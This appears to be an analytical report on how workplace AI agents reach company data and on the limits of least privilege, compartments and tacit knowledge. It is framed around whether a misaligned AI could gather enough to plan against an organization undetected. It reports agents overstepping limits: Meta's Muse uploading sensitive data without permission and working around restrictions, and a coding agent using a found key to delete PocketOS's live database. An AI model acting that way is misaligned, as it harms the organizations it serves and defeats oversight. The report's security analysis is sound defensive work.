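Later in 2026, several vendors began selling agents that work for a whole team. In April, Salesforce, which owns the team-chat program Slack, announced features that let its assistant Slackbot work with outside services, according to Techzine's *Anthropic Claude Tag is an AI colleague for Slack*. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presented agents that a team sets up once and shares in ChatGPT or Slack. They run in the cloud, so they can keep working when nobody is at a desk. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) name Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, as another such product. They studied a similar agent that Google researchers had helped to develop. Teams could give that agent the same access as a human colleague.

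According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), an administrator decides what such an agent can read by selecting the Slack channels that Claude joins and the tools, data and code it can use in each. Everyone in a channel shares the same Claude, which follows the conversation and remembers relevant information. Its memories stay within the channels the administrator has grouped together, so a Claude for the sales team does not pass them to one for the engineers. With permission, it can also learn from other channels and data sources. Anthropic says that Claude does not report from private channels, but this does not rule out its reading them.

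At the hospital, this would let the agent see different information than it saw through the purchasing officer's account. It would read what everyone on the team wrote in the purchasing channel, including arguments she missed while on holiday. It would not see her mailbox unless somebody connected it, although staff who message Claude privately can let it use their personal connectors. Anthropic says that following channels this way gives Claude the tacit knowledge it needs, but it describes Claude reading messages that staff have already written.

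The makers guard against unwanted changes more strictly than against unnecessary reading. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions that change data require human approval by default, though the agent's builder can relax this. It lists no matching default for reading. What an agent can read depends on the source program's permissions, the connections that administrators enable and how the agent logs in. In Anthropic's setup guide for Claude Tag, administrators connect their tools before they test Claude in a private channel.

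These defaults fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of a trial period when it comes to actions, but much less when it comes to reading. Defaults only show what vendors recommend, though, and the narrow permissions that CIOL described in February suggest that many customers were more cautious, or slower.

### Personal agents

On September 8, 2026, Meta released Muse, an agent for individuals, in the United States. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each person chooses which apps Muse connects to and how much it may do in them. For example, a person can let Muse only read email, or also send it. Muse runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer in Meta's cloud), so it keeps working after the person closes the app. A separate agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse does on the internet. Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, and it asks before it sends an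 email or buys something.

Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* reports that Meta's agent Muse has ready-made connectors to Google Workspace and several consumer services, and can set up its own link to any other service that offers a public programming interface. Vishal Shah, Meta's head of AI products, told Engadget that users would have to get "more and more comfortable with giving it access to more".

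Muse also exceeded its settings in some early tests. *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites internal posts in which Meta employees described Muse uploading sensitive information without permission. In another case, someone asked an agent to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it worked around its restrictions and exposed private photos. Meta had already delayed the launch from April to make the product more secure. These are anecdotes from staff looking for faults, so we can't infer from them how often Muse exceeds its permissions, but they show that a user's settings don't fully determine what the agent can reach.

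OpenAI followed with Dots on September 29. The Japanese version of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says that each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins. OpenAI also offers specialist dots for organizations. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's Dots explained* says that a dot carries context between apps, so a user can start a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack.

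When a dot has no assigned task, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research in the connected apps. In this mode it can read but can't send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. These limits guard against unwanted actions, but the dot can still learn from what it reads. Anthropic's mail and file connectors are meant to fetch only the minimum that a request needs. When an agent reads between requests, there is no request to determine that minimum, and what it reads depends on what its developer or user has told it to look for.

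### Use that employers have not approved

In many companies, staff read work mail on their own phones. If an employee connects a personal agent to that account, the agent may reach company data with only the employee's permission. IT departments call such unapproved tools shadow AI. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern*, Dominik Angerer, chief executive of the software company Storyblok, traces the worry back to Apple's Siri because it could read emails off the screen. He suggests that companies issue their own devices and that staff connect only services the IT department has approved. Javed Hasan, who runs the security company Lineaje, thinks the productivity gains are large enough to make employees forget about security.

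Employees have used chatbots without approval since chatbots first appeared, but this use can now expose more material. An employee who might once have pasted a single contract into a chat window can now connect a work mailbox, which may expose years of messages and new ones as they arrive.

The employer may also lose control over what happens to the data. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026), published shortly before Muse came out, noted that Meta's privacy policy allowed it to use any data people shared, including data from business Google accounts, to train future AI systems and target advertisements. For Muse, Meta lets users opt out of training and says it keeps their conversations away from its advertising systems. But the employee decides whether to opt out, even though the mail belongs to the employer.

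Nobody has good figures on how often people give AI systems access to workplace data. The Indian Express cites an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. That includes people who tried it once or use it only for recipes, and it is unclear how many connected a work account.

### Firms, licences, connections and reading

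In reports of AI adoption, it is easy to confuse how many firms use AI, how many staff have a licence, how many systems an AI can reach, and how much data it reads. Suppose the hospital buys 500 licences, 40 employees connect their mailboxes, and the assistant opens five messages on a typical request. The hospital counts as one firm that uses AI, but the pessimistic argument depends mainly on how many messages the assistant opens and which ones.

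**Firms that use AI.** The US Census Bureau's business survey found that about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, based on its broader question about AI use. This is the best measure of how widely AI has spread, but it counts a bakery that drafts advertisements with a chatbot the same as a bank with agents in every department. Because most American firms are small, the percentage is a poor guide to the share of workers or records involved. McKinsey's August 2026 survey of large companies found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. That figure is more relevant to how much workplace data AI systems can reach, though a company may describe itself as "scaling" when its agents still have access to very little data. Both surveys may undercount AI use because respondents may not know about shadow AI.

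**Staff with a licence.** Vendors know how many seats they sell, but they choose when to publish the number. TechBullion's *Sunnov Investment*, an investment firm's commentary that appears to date from early 2026, reports more than 7 million workplace seats for ChatGPT, about nine times as many as a year earlier. That figure is second-hand and probably out of date, and a paid seat shows only that someone is allowed to use the product. Use was also growing in 2026. In May, an OpenAI vice-president told TechRadar, in *'We see it as the biggest opportunity'*, that the company's agent Codex had gone from three to four million weekly users in 15 days, and that non-technical workers accounted for 40% of its use.

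**Systems connected.** No published figure gives the number of systems connected. The nearest substitute comes from *Enterprise signals*, OpenAI's analysis of its business customers, which compares the top 10% of firms by AI use with typical firms, those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. In the top group, 21% of weekly active users used plugins, compared with 9% in typical firms. These percentages give only a rough idea of how many systems AI agents could reach, because a plugin can consist largely of instructions and one plugin may link to several databases. They also exclude licence holders who were inactive that week. Among OpenAI's own staff, the share using plugins was 95%.

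In an earlier edition of its figures, OpenAI found that heavy-using firms differed from typical firms far more in their use of agents and connected apps than in how much they uploaded files and searched. OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals* reported that heavy-using firms sent 16 times as many Codex messages per worker as typical firms. So typical firms still mostly give material to an AI themselves, much as the purchasing officer did in 2023, while the most active customers let it look for material.

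The gap between these groups has widened fast by OpenAI's preferred measure, output tokens per active user. The heaviest-using firms produced 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. The ratio was largest in information and technology (11.7) and smallest in manufacturing (5.3). OpenAI re-ranks the firms every month, so the top tenth in June may not be the same companies as in January.

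Agents have also moved into departments whose records describe people and decisions. Between February and the summer, weekly Codex users among enterprise customers grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, but only 5-fold in engineering. OpenAI gives no head counts, so the large multiples may reflect small starting numbers. Health care ranks sixth or seventh of eight industries on each of OpenAI's four measures of adoption, so the hospital would be an unusually eager customer.

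An assistant that works through an employee's account can access what that employee can, so its reach also depends on who uses it. OpenAI's companion study found that, six months after a company adopted ChatGPT, early-career staff sent 13 more messages a week than executives did. Junior employees usually have narrower access to contracts, personnel matters and board papers. Average use may therefore overstate how often AI systems have access to the records that a plan against an organization would need. An agent with its own account could avoid this limit if administrators gave it wide access.

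Output tokens measure how much a model writes, which can be very different from how much it reads. An agent that goes through 500 emails of 150 words each reads about 100,000 tokens, but its answer to whether a supplier had ever missed a delivery might take only 50. A coding agent can write thousands of lines from a short instruction. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that business users' weekly requests to its most capable models grew 3.5-fold per active user between April 20 and November 22, 2026, while their requests to all models grew 1.4-fold. Request counts don't measure reading either, because a request can involve one sentence or a whole archive.

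Without counts of the files and messages that agents open, any estimate of how much they read is a guess. Some employers could get these counts from existing records. Claude Tag gives administrators a log of everything Claude has done, and Muse shows each user a full record of its actions. Companies could then compare the number of files and messages an agent opened with the number it had permission to open.

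Reasonable guesses about how much an AI system would read vary widely. The purchasing officer's five-year mailbox would hold about 65,000 messages. An assistant that opens five messages per request and handles 20 requests a day would open at most 26,000 in a year. Far fewer of these would be different messages, because it would keep returning to the same suppliers and approvals. An agent that reads in its idle hours could get through all 65,000 within days. Both would have the same licence and permissions, and a survey of AI adoption would count them the same way.

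## What permissions and separate compartments keep out of view

The purchasing officer's agent worked through her account, so it could read five years of her mail but not the legal department's folder, which she couldn't open either. Permissions like these limit what any AI system can learn from its job. How much they would hide from a misaligned AI depends on how narrowly organizations set them and on whether several agents can combine the information each can access.

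### Least privilege and need-to-know

The rule of least privilege dates from the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors. But a privilege can be permission to read a file as well as to change it, so the rule also limits what a program can learn.

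The rule hides different things depending on the job. A hospital that applied it perfectly would still show its purchasing agent the approval routes, but would withhold related material outside the job, such as personnel files, the dispute with the distributor and the records of old fraud investigations.

Compartmentalization comes from government secrecy. A security clearance shows that officials trust a person with secrets up to a certain level, but the person may read a particular secret only if their work requires it, a rule called need-to-know. Governments keep separate lists of the people admitted to the most sensitive programs. Citizendium's *Principle of Least Privilege* gives the example of a planned military operation. The troops' trainers need to know the general surroundings and tactics to expect. The soldiers learn some context in training, but not enough to give an enemy analyst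 a detailed account.

Least privilege limits what each person or program can open, while compartmentalization also limits what passes between them. In its strictest form, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete isolation, no information can flow between compartments. They also define confinement, which lets a borrowed program use data but ensures that the program cannot release it. A hospital that rents an agent from a vendor would want confinement but may have to settle for a contract that bars the vendor from training on its data.

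### A borrowed account or an identity of its own

An agent can use an employee's account, and every program it opens then treats it as that employee. Administrators can instead give it its own identity, with separate keys and permissions, as they would for a new colleague. Using an employee's account is easier. In IT Brew's *AI agent data access has risk potential*, Storyblok's Dominik Angerer says that most people he knows of log in as themselves, which gives the agent the same rights they have.

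Those rights may go far beyond the agent's task. The agent only orders supplies, but the purchasing officer's account also covers her work on a hiring panel and her appraisals of two junior colleagues. The hospital's logs would record her name whether she or the agent opened a file. Fisher (2026) objects to agents using people's credentials in this way in *Back to the Future*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the Japanese technology site @IT, the post warns that shared credentials make it hard to tell who did what, and that an agent may find unsecured login details and use them to widen its own access.

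If the hospital's agent had its own identity, it could have access to only the contract folder and the ordering system. It would never see who wrote to whom in the officer's mailbox, so it wouldn't discover that copying in the deputy speeds up approvals, and its orders would wait for days. But an agent with its own identity that serves four departments may have wider access than anyone who works in just one of them.

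Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. It found that 52% of organizations have agents act under an identity for an application or other software, 43% under a shared account, 36% under an identity dedicated to the agent and 31% as a human user. The figures add up to more than 100% because many organizations use several of these methods. Shared accounts fit least privilege worst, because a login used by five programs needs all the rights that any of them needs, which gives each program the rights of all five.

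### What a search tool inherits

An AI assistant that searches company files usually relies on separate software to enforce permissions. The software copies each document's text into an index, along with its access control list, which names the accounts and groups that may open it. When the purchasing officer asks a question, the software looks up her account and groups, discards every document whose list includes none of these, and passes the remaining passages that best match her question to the model. The model can't override this check because it happens outside the model.

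The filter checks that the officer may open a document, but not that she needs it. Suppose she moved from payroll to purchasing and nobody removed her from the payroll group, and that someone in personnel once shared a folder of disciplinary letters with all staff by mistake. She doesn't open the payroll files or the letters, because she has no reason to look and doesn't know that the folder of letters exists. But the assistant searches both every time she asks a question. If she asks for complaints about a supplier, it may return a letter about a colleague who accepted gifts from that supplier.

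In Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, IT leaders report limiting an agent to an employee's existing permissions, which the employee may have accumulated over years. Before AI search, much of what those permissions cover was protected because it took effort to find. A good search tool removes that protection even if nobody changes a permission.

Files can also contain keys to other files. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* describes an incident at the company PocketOS in April 2026. A coding agent in a test environment ran into a login error, found a key unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. A key like that can also let an agent read data outside its task.

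### How well companies keep their own rules

The most detailed recent figures come from Delinea (2026), a company that sells access controls. Its two September surveys covered 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 employees outside IT, all at organizations with at least 500 staff that already used AI, across eight countries. Among the leaders, 99.7% said their organization had a formal policy on which data AI tools may access, but only about half said it checked access against the policy in real time. For 42%, there was no automatic way to remove an AI system's access when a session ended. Some organizations withdraw access on a schedule, while others wait for an audit or rely on employees to disconnect the tool.

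In the same survey, 87% of the leaders said that an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. According to Clubic, about three-quarters of these (roughly 65% of all the leaders) had confirmed it, and the others presumably only suspected it. An agent can exceed its intended scope without bypassing any permission, for example by reading payroll files through the officer's forgotten group membership. Such cases are easy to miss, and only 19% of organizations noticed the latest one as it happened.

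All of this is self-reported, and Delinea benefits if its customers worry. The 99.7% is also hard to believe, because only 37% of security leaders reported a formal AI policy in the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*. Delinea left out small firms and firms that don't use AI, which explains some of the difference, but its respondents may also have counted a brief mention in a staff handbook as a policy. The 42% is easier to accept, because IT leaders have little reason to invent a weakness in their own systems.

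There is little independent evidence. An industry association produced the January survey of 228 professionals, but ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* notes that it was commissioned by Aembit, which sells access controls for agents. In the survey, 74% said that agents often receive more access than they need, while 57% had moderate or high confidence that their own organization's agents had appropriate access. Some respondents must have held both views, perhaps because they thought the problem was mostly in other organizations.

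Auditors provide something closer to an outside check. In Delinea's October 2026 survey of 1,000 senior finance leaders in the United States and Britain, 95% were confident their access controls would withstand an external audit. Yet 26% said auditors had raised the same access problem in consecutive years, and 25% had problems that had been open for three years or more. These problems concern access in general, not only access by AI, but an agent that uses an employee's account inherits the same faults. Some leaders also reported agents that kept running after the person who deployed them had left the organization.

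These surveys make it likely that in many companies the actual limits on access are much looser than the written ones, but none of them counted the files that agents opened without needing them.

### What official guidance recommends

Governments have advised much tighter limits. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with another US agency and one each from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends that organizations never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, starting with little access and expanding it in phases, and having the software check permissions at every use. If the software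 checks them only when the agent starts, the agent can keep using a right after somebody withdraws it.

One of the agencies' warnings closely resembles the invented example of the hospital agent. An organization puts an agent in charge of procurement, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to avoid friction, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's permissions. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to be doing its work. The agencies are mostly concerned with outside attackers here, though they also warn that AI systems may deceive people. A misaligned agent wouldn't need an attacker, because it would already have this access.

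NIST is still working on detailed instructions. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked companies how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten principles. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them, every agent should have an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people it works for, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the work as open for comments after the principles appeared.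 ("SI" stands for "super intelligence," which US agencies have had to call AI since a September 2026 executive order.)

### Fifty agents with 5% each

Least privilege applies to one agent at a time, but a large company may run dozens. Suppose it has 50 agents and each can open 5% of its documents. If all 50 have identical rights, together they can open only 5%. If each agent's share is independent of the others', the chance that a given document is closed to all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so together they can open about 92%.

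Most companies probably fall between these cases, because colleagues share some files but not others. If the 50 agents belonged to five departments, with identical access rights within each department and independent rights between them, together they could read 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of the documents. Strict compartments raise the total because they reduce overlap. If a company divided all its documents into 20 equal, separate compartments with one agent in each, each agent could read 5% of the documents and all 20 together could read 100%.

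Halving each agent's access would therefore reduce their combined reach by much less than half. If the company cut each agent's share from 5% to 2.5%, the combined reach in the independent case would fall only from 92% to 72%. Whether the agents can exchange what they find matters much more, especially for a plan that requires several documents. The table shows the chances for 50 agents with independent 5% shares.

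| Documents the plan requires | Some single agent can open them all | The 50 agents can open them all between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 12% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 79% |

Documents on the same subject are usually in the same folder, so an agent that can open one purchasing file can probably open the next. The figures in the middle column are therefore too low for a plan that stays within one department. They may be about right for a plan that needs a contract from purchasing, a rota from personnel and a report from the fraud team, and in that case compartments would be a serious obstacle.

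That protection lasts only while the compartments stay separate, and companies have ordinary reasons to connect them. Companies let one agent pass work to another, give agents shared notes, or put one agent in charge of coordinating several others. The six agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on every handoff and a single log of all exchanges between agents. With that log, a company could at least see what had passed between compartments.

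Even a well-controlled handoff can reveal something about restricted material. Suppose the purchasing agent asks the legal department's agent whether it may order from the distributor and is told "not before March." The purchasing agent has learned that there is an obstacle and roughly when it will end, without opening the legal folder.

### Harmless records that are revealing together

Records that are harmless one by one can reveal something sensitive in combination, a problem security specialists call aggregation. At the hospital, for example, nobody would think of restricting the shared leave calendar, the approvals log or the staff newsletter. The calendar shows that the finance director will be away for the last two weeks of August. The log shows that only his deputy signs large orders in his absence. The newsletter gives the deputy's last day as August 15. Anyone who reads all three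 can tell that somebody new to the task will be checking the hospital's largest orders for those two weeks.

A permission system doesn't catch this because it checks one document at a time. Each of the three records has its own access list, but the conclusion drawn from them doesn't. Booth and colleagues pose an open question to companies: when an agent gets access to new tools, how should anyone decide how sensitive its combined data are, and whether the user who asked for an answer is entitled to see it?

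Secrecy officials have had a written rule for a version of this problem. Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, allowed them to classify a collection of unclassified items if the items together revealed a connection that none revealed alone. But an official has to notice the connection first, which is feasible for a report that someone is about to file and much harder when an agent assembles a different collection for every request.

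Companies have an older defense against dangerous combinations of access. Segregation of duties prevents the same person from, say, both adding a supplier and paying it. This rule covers actions rather than knowledge, and oversight is patchy even for actions. In Delinea's October survey, only 46% of the finance leaders said that their organizations continuously monitored the combined access that people and programs had across applications. An equivalent rule for knowledge would have to list the facts that no single agent may know in combination, and few companies could write that list.

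Most people who read the calendar, the log and the newsletter wouldn't connect them, because they'd have no reason to. An agent might not either, but one that schedules large orders has a legitimate reason to work out who will be there to sign them, and it can consult all three records in seconds.

### What restriction costs

The SAP experiment showed how poorly an assistant follows company policy without the relevant documents, so every restriction on job data can make an agent worse at its job. Employers also don't know in advance which data a job will require. One solution is to give the agent little access at first and let it ask for more. But as @IT's summary of Fisher's post explains, people who receive constant requests start approving them by reflex. NIST describes an alternative in which someone approves a plan beforehand, much like a pilot's flight plan, and the system stops the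 agent if it departs from the plan.

Temporary access limits what an attacker can take on a given day, but withdrawing a permission doesn't erase what an agent has already written in its notes. Suppose an agent gets access to 1% of the documents each day and loses it every evening. If the daily selections were independent, the agent would have had access to about 92% of the documents after 250 working days. An organization that wants to limit the information an agent keeps has to delete its notes as well as withdraw its access.

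Many organizations don't get as far as these choices. In a Delinea survey from March 2026 of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, 90% of organizations pressured their security teams to loosen identity controls for AI projects, and 59% said they had no workable alternative to permanent privileged access for agents and other automated accounts. Biometric Update's *Pressure to adopt AI has led to critical security gaps for enterprises* quotes the report's conclusion that "when security introduces friction, speed frequently wins." In the September surveys, 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed the approval process for AI tools. These findings fit the pessimistic case, in which commercial pressure keeps widening access.

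That pressure is weak for data that a job doesn't require. A purchasing agent, for example, doesn't need most of the records that would show a dishonest planner how irregularities are investigated and by whom. Least privilege is therefore easiest to apply to some of the facts that a misaligned AI would most need to avoid getting caught. When companies fail to restrict access to these facts, neglect is probably a bigger reason than difficulty, such as when nobody removes an old group membership or corrects a folder shared with all staff.

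Security work is the exception. Booth and colleagues list analyzing security information among the likely uses of agents in companies, and note that it carries higher risk because the data are so sensitive. If a hospital asked an agent to review its fraud alerts, least privilege would allow the agent to see which alerts staff investigate and which they ignore, because it couldn't do the job otherwise.

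## Knowledge that never reaches the records

Permissions can't give an AI system access to what nobody wrote down, such as why the head of purchasing avoids the tubing supplier. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi studied this kind of knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell," and gave the example that people can recognize a friend's face among a thousand strangers but can't explain how.

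The head of purchasing, by contrast, could explain her reason in a sentence if somebody asked. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret, assume that everyone knows it, or never noticed that it mattered. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the balance that keeps a cyclist upright. A physicist can write down the mechanics, but nobody learns to ride by reading them. Collective tacit knowledge is held in a community's practices. To ride through city traffic, a cyclist also has to know what a driver's glance means in that city and which rules people there ignore. These conventions keep changing, and Collins thought that people could learn them only by taking part in the community's life.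 Hayek's knowledge of time and place is mostly relational, while Scott's *mētis* includes the other two kinds.

An AI could learn a lot of relational knowledge from logs. An assumption that everybody shares often appears in writing when a newcomer breaks it and a colleague corrects him, though a secret that one person keeps may leave no trace. Logs contain little somatic knowledge, such as a nurse's sense that a clamp isn't holding, but an agent that works only through software rarely needs it.

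Collective knowledge is harder to judge. Collins's account implies that an AI can't acquire it by reading alone. But *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that understanding natural language takes some tacit knowledge, and language models plainly have enough of it to interpret vague requests. The models learned it from the public text of millions of people, however, and the conventions of one hospital office may appear only in that office's messages.

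### Putting practice into words

The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka studied how organizations draw such knowledge from their members. His 1994 theory describes four processes. In socialization, an apprentice picks up a skill by working beside somebody who has it. In externalization, people find words, metaphors or diagrams for what they know. In combination, they merge existing documents into new ones, and in internalization, they practice a written procedure until it becomes a habit.

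Nonaka's best-known example is a home bread machine that the Japanese company Matsushita developed in the 1980s. The prototypes kneaded badly, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel. She noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it, which nobody would have learned from the hotel's recipes. The engineers then added ribs inside the machine to imitate the twist.

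An agent that reads five years of mail can combine the information in it very quickly, but it relies on people to write down what they know, and they often record only the normal case. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that organizations write down what to do when things go as expected, while experienced staff also know where the rules fail. They cite the anthropologist Julian Orr's study of photocopier technicians, who used stories about past repairs that the official manuals left out to help diagnose difficult faults.

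Li and Zhao propose a procedure for collecting such exceptions, called O-I-B-A-R after its five steps (open, is, but, action, result). A manager starts with a judgment that could turn out wrong, for example that staff should acknowledge a customer's feelings before discussing a solution (open). The manager notes when this works, such as with an upset customer who hasn't yet said what she wants (is). Then the manager recalls a real failure, such as a customer who kept asking for the amount of his refund and grew more frustrated with every expression of sympathy (but). The cases differ in whether the customer wants to be heard or wants a number, so staff should find that out before they act (action). The outcome may confirm the rule, change when it applies, or reveal a consideration nobody had thought of (result).

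Li and Zhao ran no experiment, so it is unclear whether rules written this way would help AI systems. But an agent with such a rule would be able to identify which fact it was missing, and could ask for it or refrain from acting.

### An agent in more than 20 teams

Vendors that put an agent in a team's chat are offering something like Nonaka's socialization. Qadri and colleagues studied an attempt at this in one large technology company, where more than 20 teams, including researchers, product groups and technical support, used an agent over five months. Their conversations contained more than 41,000 turns, including over 11,000 responses from the agent.

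The agent had its own account, and each instance served a single team. Every member had to consent before the agent joined. An administrator then chose the folders, documents and bug lists it could open by default, and members could share other files with it as they would with a colleague. It could start private conversations only with people on an approved list, and the developers kept the content of private conversations out of its group chats. Anyone could add the tag #NoAgent to a message or document to stop the agent from reading it.

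Even so, the agent broke rules that people in the teams followed without thinking. It treated every file as equally current, so it cited old or speculative notes very confidently. It also flagged differences between successive drafts as contradictions, and one morning a group of developers lost working time to its comments. It tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs, although executives don't fix bugs. When one participant told colleagues that a poster was going well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft, which was in a folder the whole team could open. It took a sarcastic joke seriously and offered to arrange meetings to settle debates the participants were enjoying. It also reacted to messages with emoji, which confused people who used them to show that somebody was dealing with a problem.

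Some of this came from the agent's design, since its developers had built it to act without being asked and to comment on how people communicated. But Qadri and colleagues also report that although the agent could measure how long people took to reply, it often could not work out what the delay meant socially. The purchasing agent in the hospital example had the same difficulty interpreting the deputy's quick replies.

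Participants' opinions of the agent differed sharply. One called it a "lifesaver." It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and it uncovered a bug in a way one participant thought no human would have tried. Others learned to ignore it or felt they had to watch everything it did. One team treated it as a new hire and gave it only low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat. Some participants moved sensitive discussions, including those about hiring, to channels the agent couldn't see, and one suspected that their team was using its chat less.

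These reactions partly support the optimistic case. An agent with a colleague's access made mistakes that everybody could see, and people became more careful around it. But it made those mistakes mainly when it acted without being asked. An agent that read the same chats and spoke only when asked would have made far fewer visible mistakes, even if it understood the team no better.

The evidence comes from interviews with 17 people in 11 of the teams, in June and July 2026. The researchers sought out both people who liked the agent and people who didn't, so the interviews can't show how common either opinion was. Four of the 17 had used the agent for only a week. The agent's developers are among the authors, but the interviewers worked independently and gave the developers only findings and anonymized quotes. Interviews like these can show that such mistakes happen in real work and how people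 respond to them, but not how often the mistakes happen, whether the agent improved over time, or whether another company, with staff less used to experimental software, would have had the same experience. The study did not analyze the logs of those 41,000 turns, which might settle some of these questions.

### Coding agents that don't notice a gap

The effect of missing local knowledge is easier to measure in software, because tests show whether code works. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on a benchmark drawn from 25 real projects. The agent had to write a missing piece of a project, with access to the rest, and succeeded only if its code passed every test. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on 19% of tasks, and on about 23% when the researchers gave it all the existing code that a correct solution relied on. Adding the agent's own summaries of that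 code made almost no further difference.

In one failed task, the agent had to set up a component that answers questions from a store of documents. Its code ran without errors but failed every test because it did not follow two unwritten conventions. One required new components to register their language model in a shared directory, where other parts of the project look it up. Without the entry, those parts silently switch to a default model and produce wrong results. The agent never looked for either convention, and its recorded reasoning showed no sign that it suspected it was missing anything.

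The researchers then let the agent practice. They removed the body of a function (a self-contained piece of code), had the agent rewrite it, and ran both versions on the same inputs. If the outputs differed, the agent revised its version, for up to three rounds. If it still failed, it could compare its work with the original. It then wrote notes on what it had missed. The software attached each note to the relevant code and displayed it automatically whenever an agent later opened that code. The researchers made this automatic because an agent won't search for information it doesn't know it lacks.

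With these notes, the success rate rose from 19% to 32%, compared with 27% for the best rival system. The percentages are consistent with a test of 131 tasks, so the lead over the rival was only six tasks. Practice mattered, since notes made by reading code without practicing gave 27%. When the agent had to search for the notes instead of seeing them automatically, the rate was 28%. The benefit varied a lot between models. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, rose from 16% to 43% with the notes, while Qwen3.6-Plus rose from 26% to 27%. On a second benchmark, of bug fixes in scientific software, the notes raised the rate from 27% to 31%.

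Jiang and colleagues overstate the case when they describe these conventions as existing only in developers' minds. The agent recovered many of them by comparing its own attempts with finished code, and two engineers who checked 75 of the notes rated their truthfulness at 4.28 out of 5 on average. Most of the conventions are relational in Collins's terms, since nobody had stated them but the agent could observe their effects.

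The agent could also fail several times in private, checking each attempt against a known right answer. A purchasing agent could practice similarly on old mail by hiding the finance director's reply to each past request, predicting it, and comparing the two. After a few hundred requests it would probably know his habits well. But it couldn't practice predicting his reaction to a fraudulent order if the mailbox contained no such orders.

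The finding about unnoticed gaps weakens the pessimistic case's assumption that an AI can tell which of its plans would fail and so avoid visible failures. These coding agents couldn't tell, and confidently submitted wrong answers. However, the finding comes from DeepSeek-V3.2's failures on tasks where a wrong answer had no consequences for the agent. A more capable agent might check more carefully if a mistake could lead to its replacement.

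### Learning standards from decisions

Researchers have also tried to recover unwritten standards from the decisions people make. Spangher and colleagues collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including software, law, journalism and humor, along with 317 million real judgments of those texts, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many votes readers gave a story. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared three methods. The first used only programs that check a text mechanically. The second added criteria written in words, which a language model applied. The third was a model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes, so it could learn patterns that nobody had stated.

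Each method's score was how often it ranked a text people preferred above one they didn't, so guessing would score 50%. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, the written criteria scored 66.5% and the trained model 79.2%. The criteria therefore captured 16.5 of the trained model's 29.2 points above chance, or about 57%. By the same measure, written criteria captured at least 85% in the fields of code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humor, fiction and peer review. Some individual tasks in code and mathematics fell below 75%.

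The gap remained after Spangher and colleagues searched for more criteria, improved the wording and used stronger models to apply them. It also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment, as one would expect from Collins's idea of collective knowledge. The researchers don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge, only that they ruled out several other explanations.

Whatever the gap consists of, the trained model learned part of a group's unwritten standard without anybody explaining it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) report a related result in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They prompted language models to put into words the knowledge implicit in experts' behavior. These explanations improved decisions and narrowed the score gap between novices and experts more than the experts' own explanations did. The researchers also report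 that the models learned from the behavior instead of copying the experts' answers. If this holds up in ordinary offices, an AI could externalize an expert's knowledge from a good record of the expert's decisions, without the expert's help.

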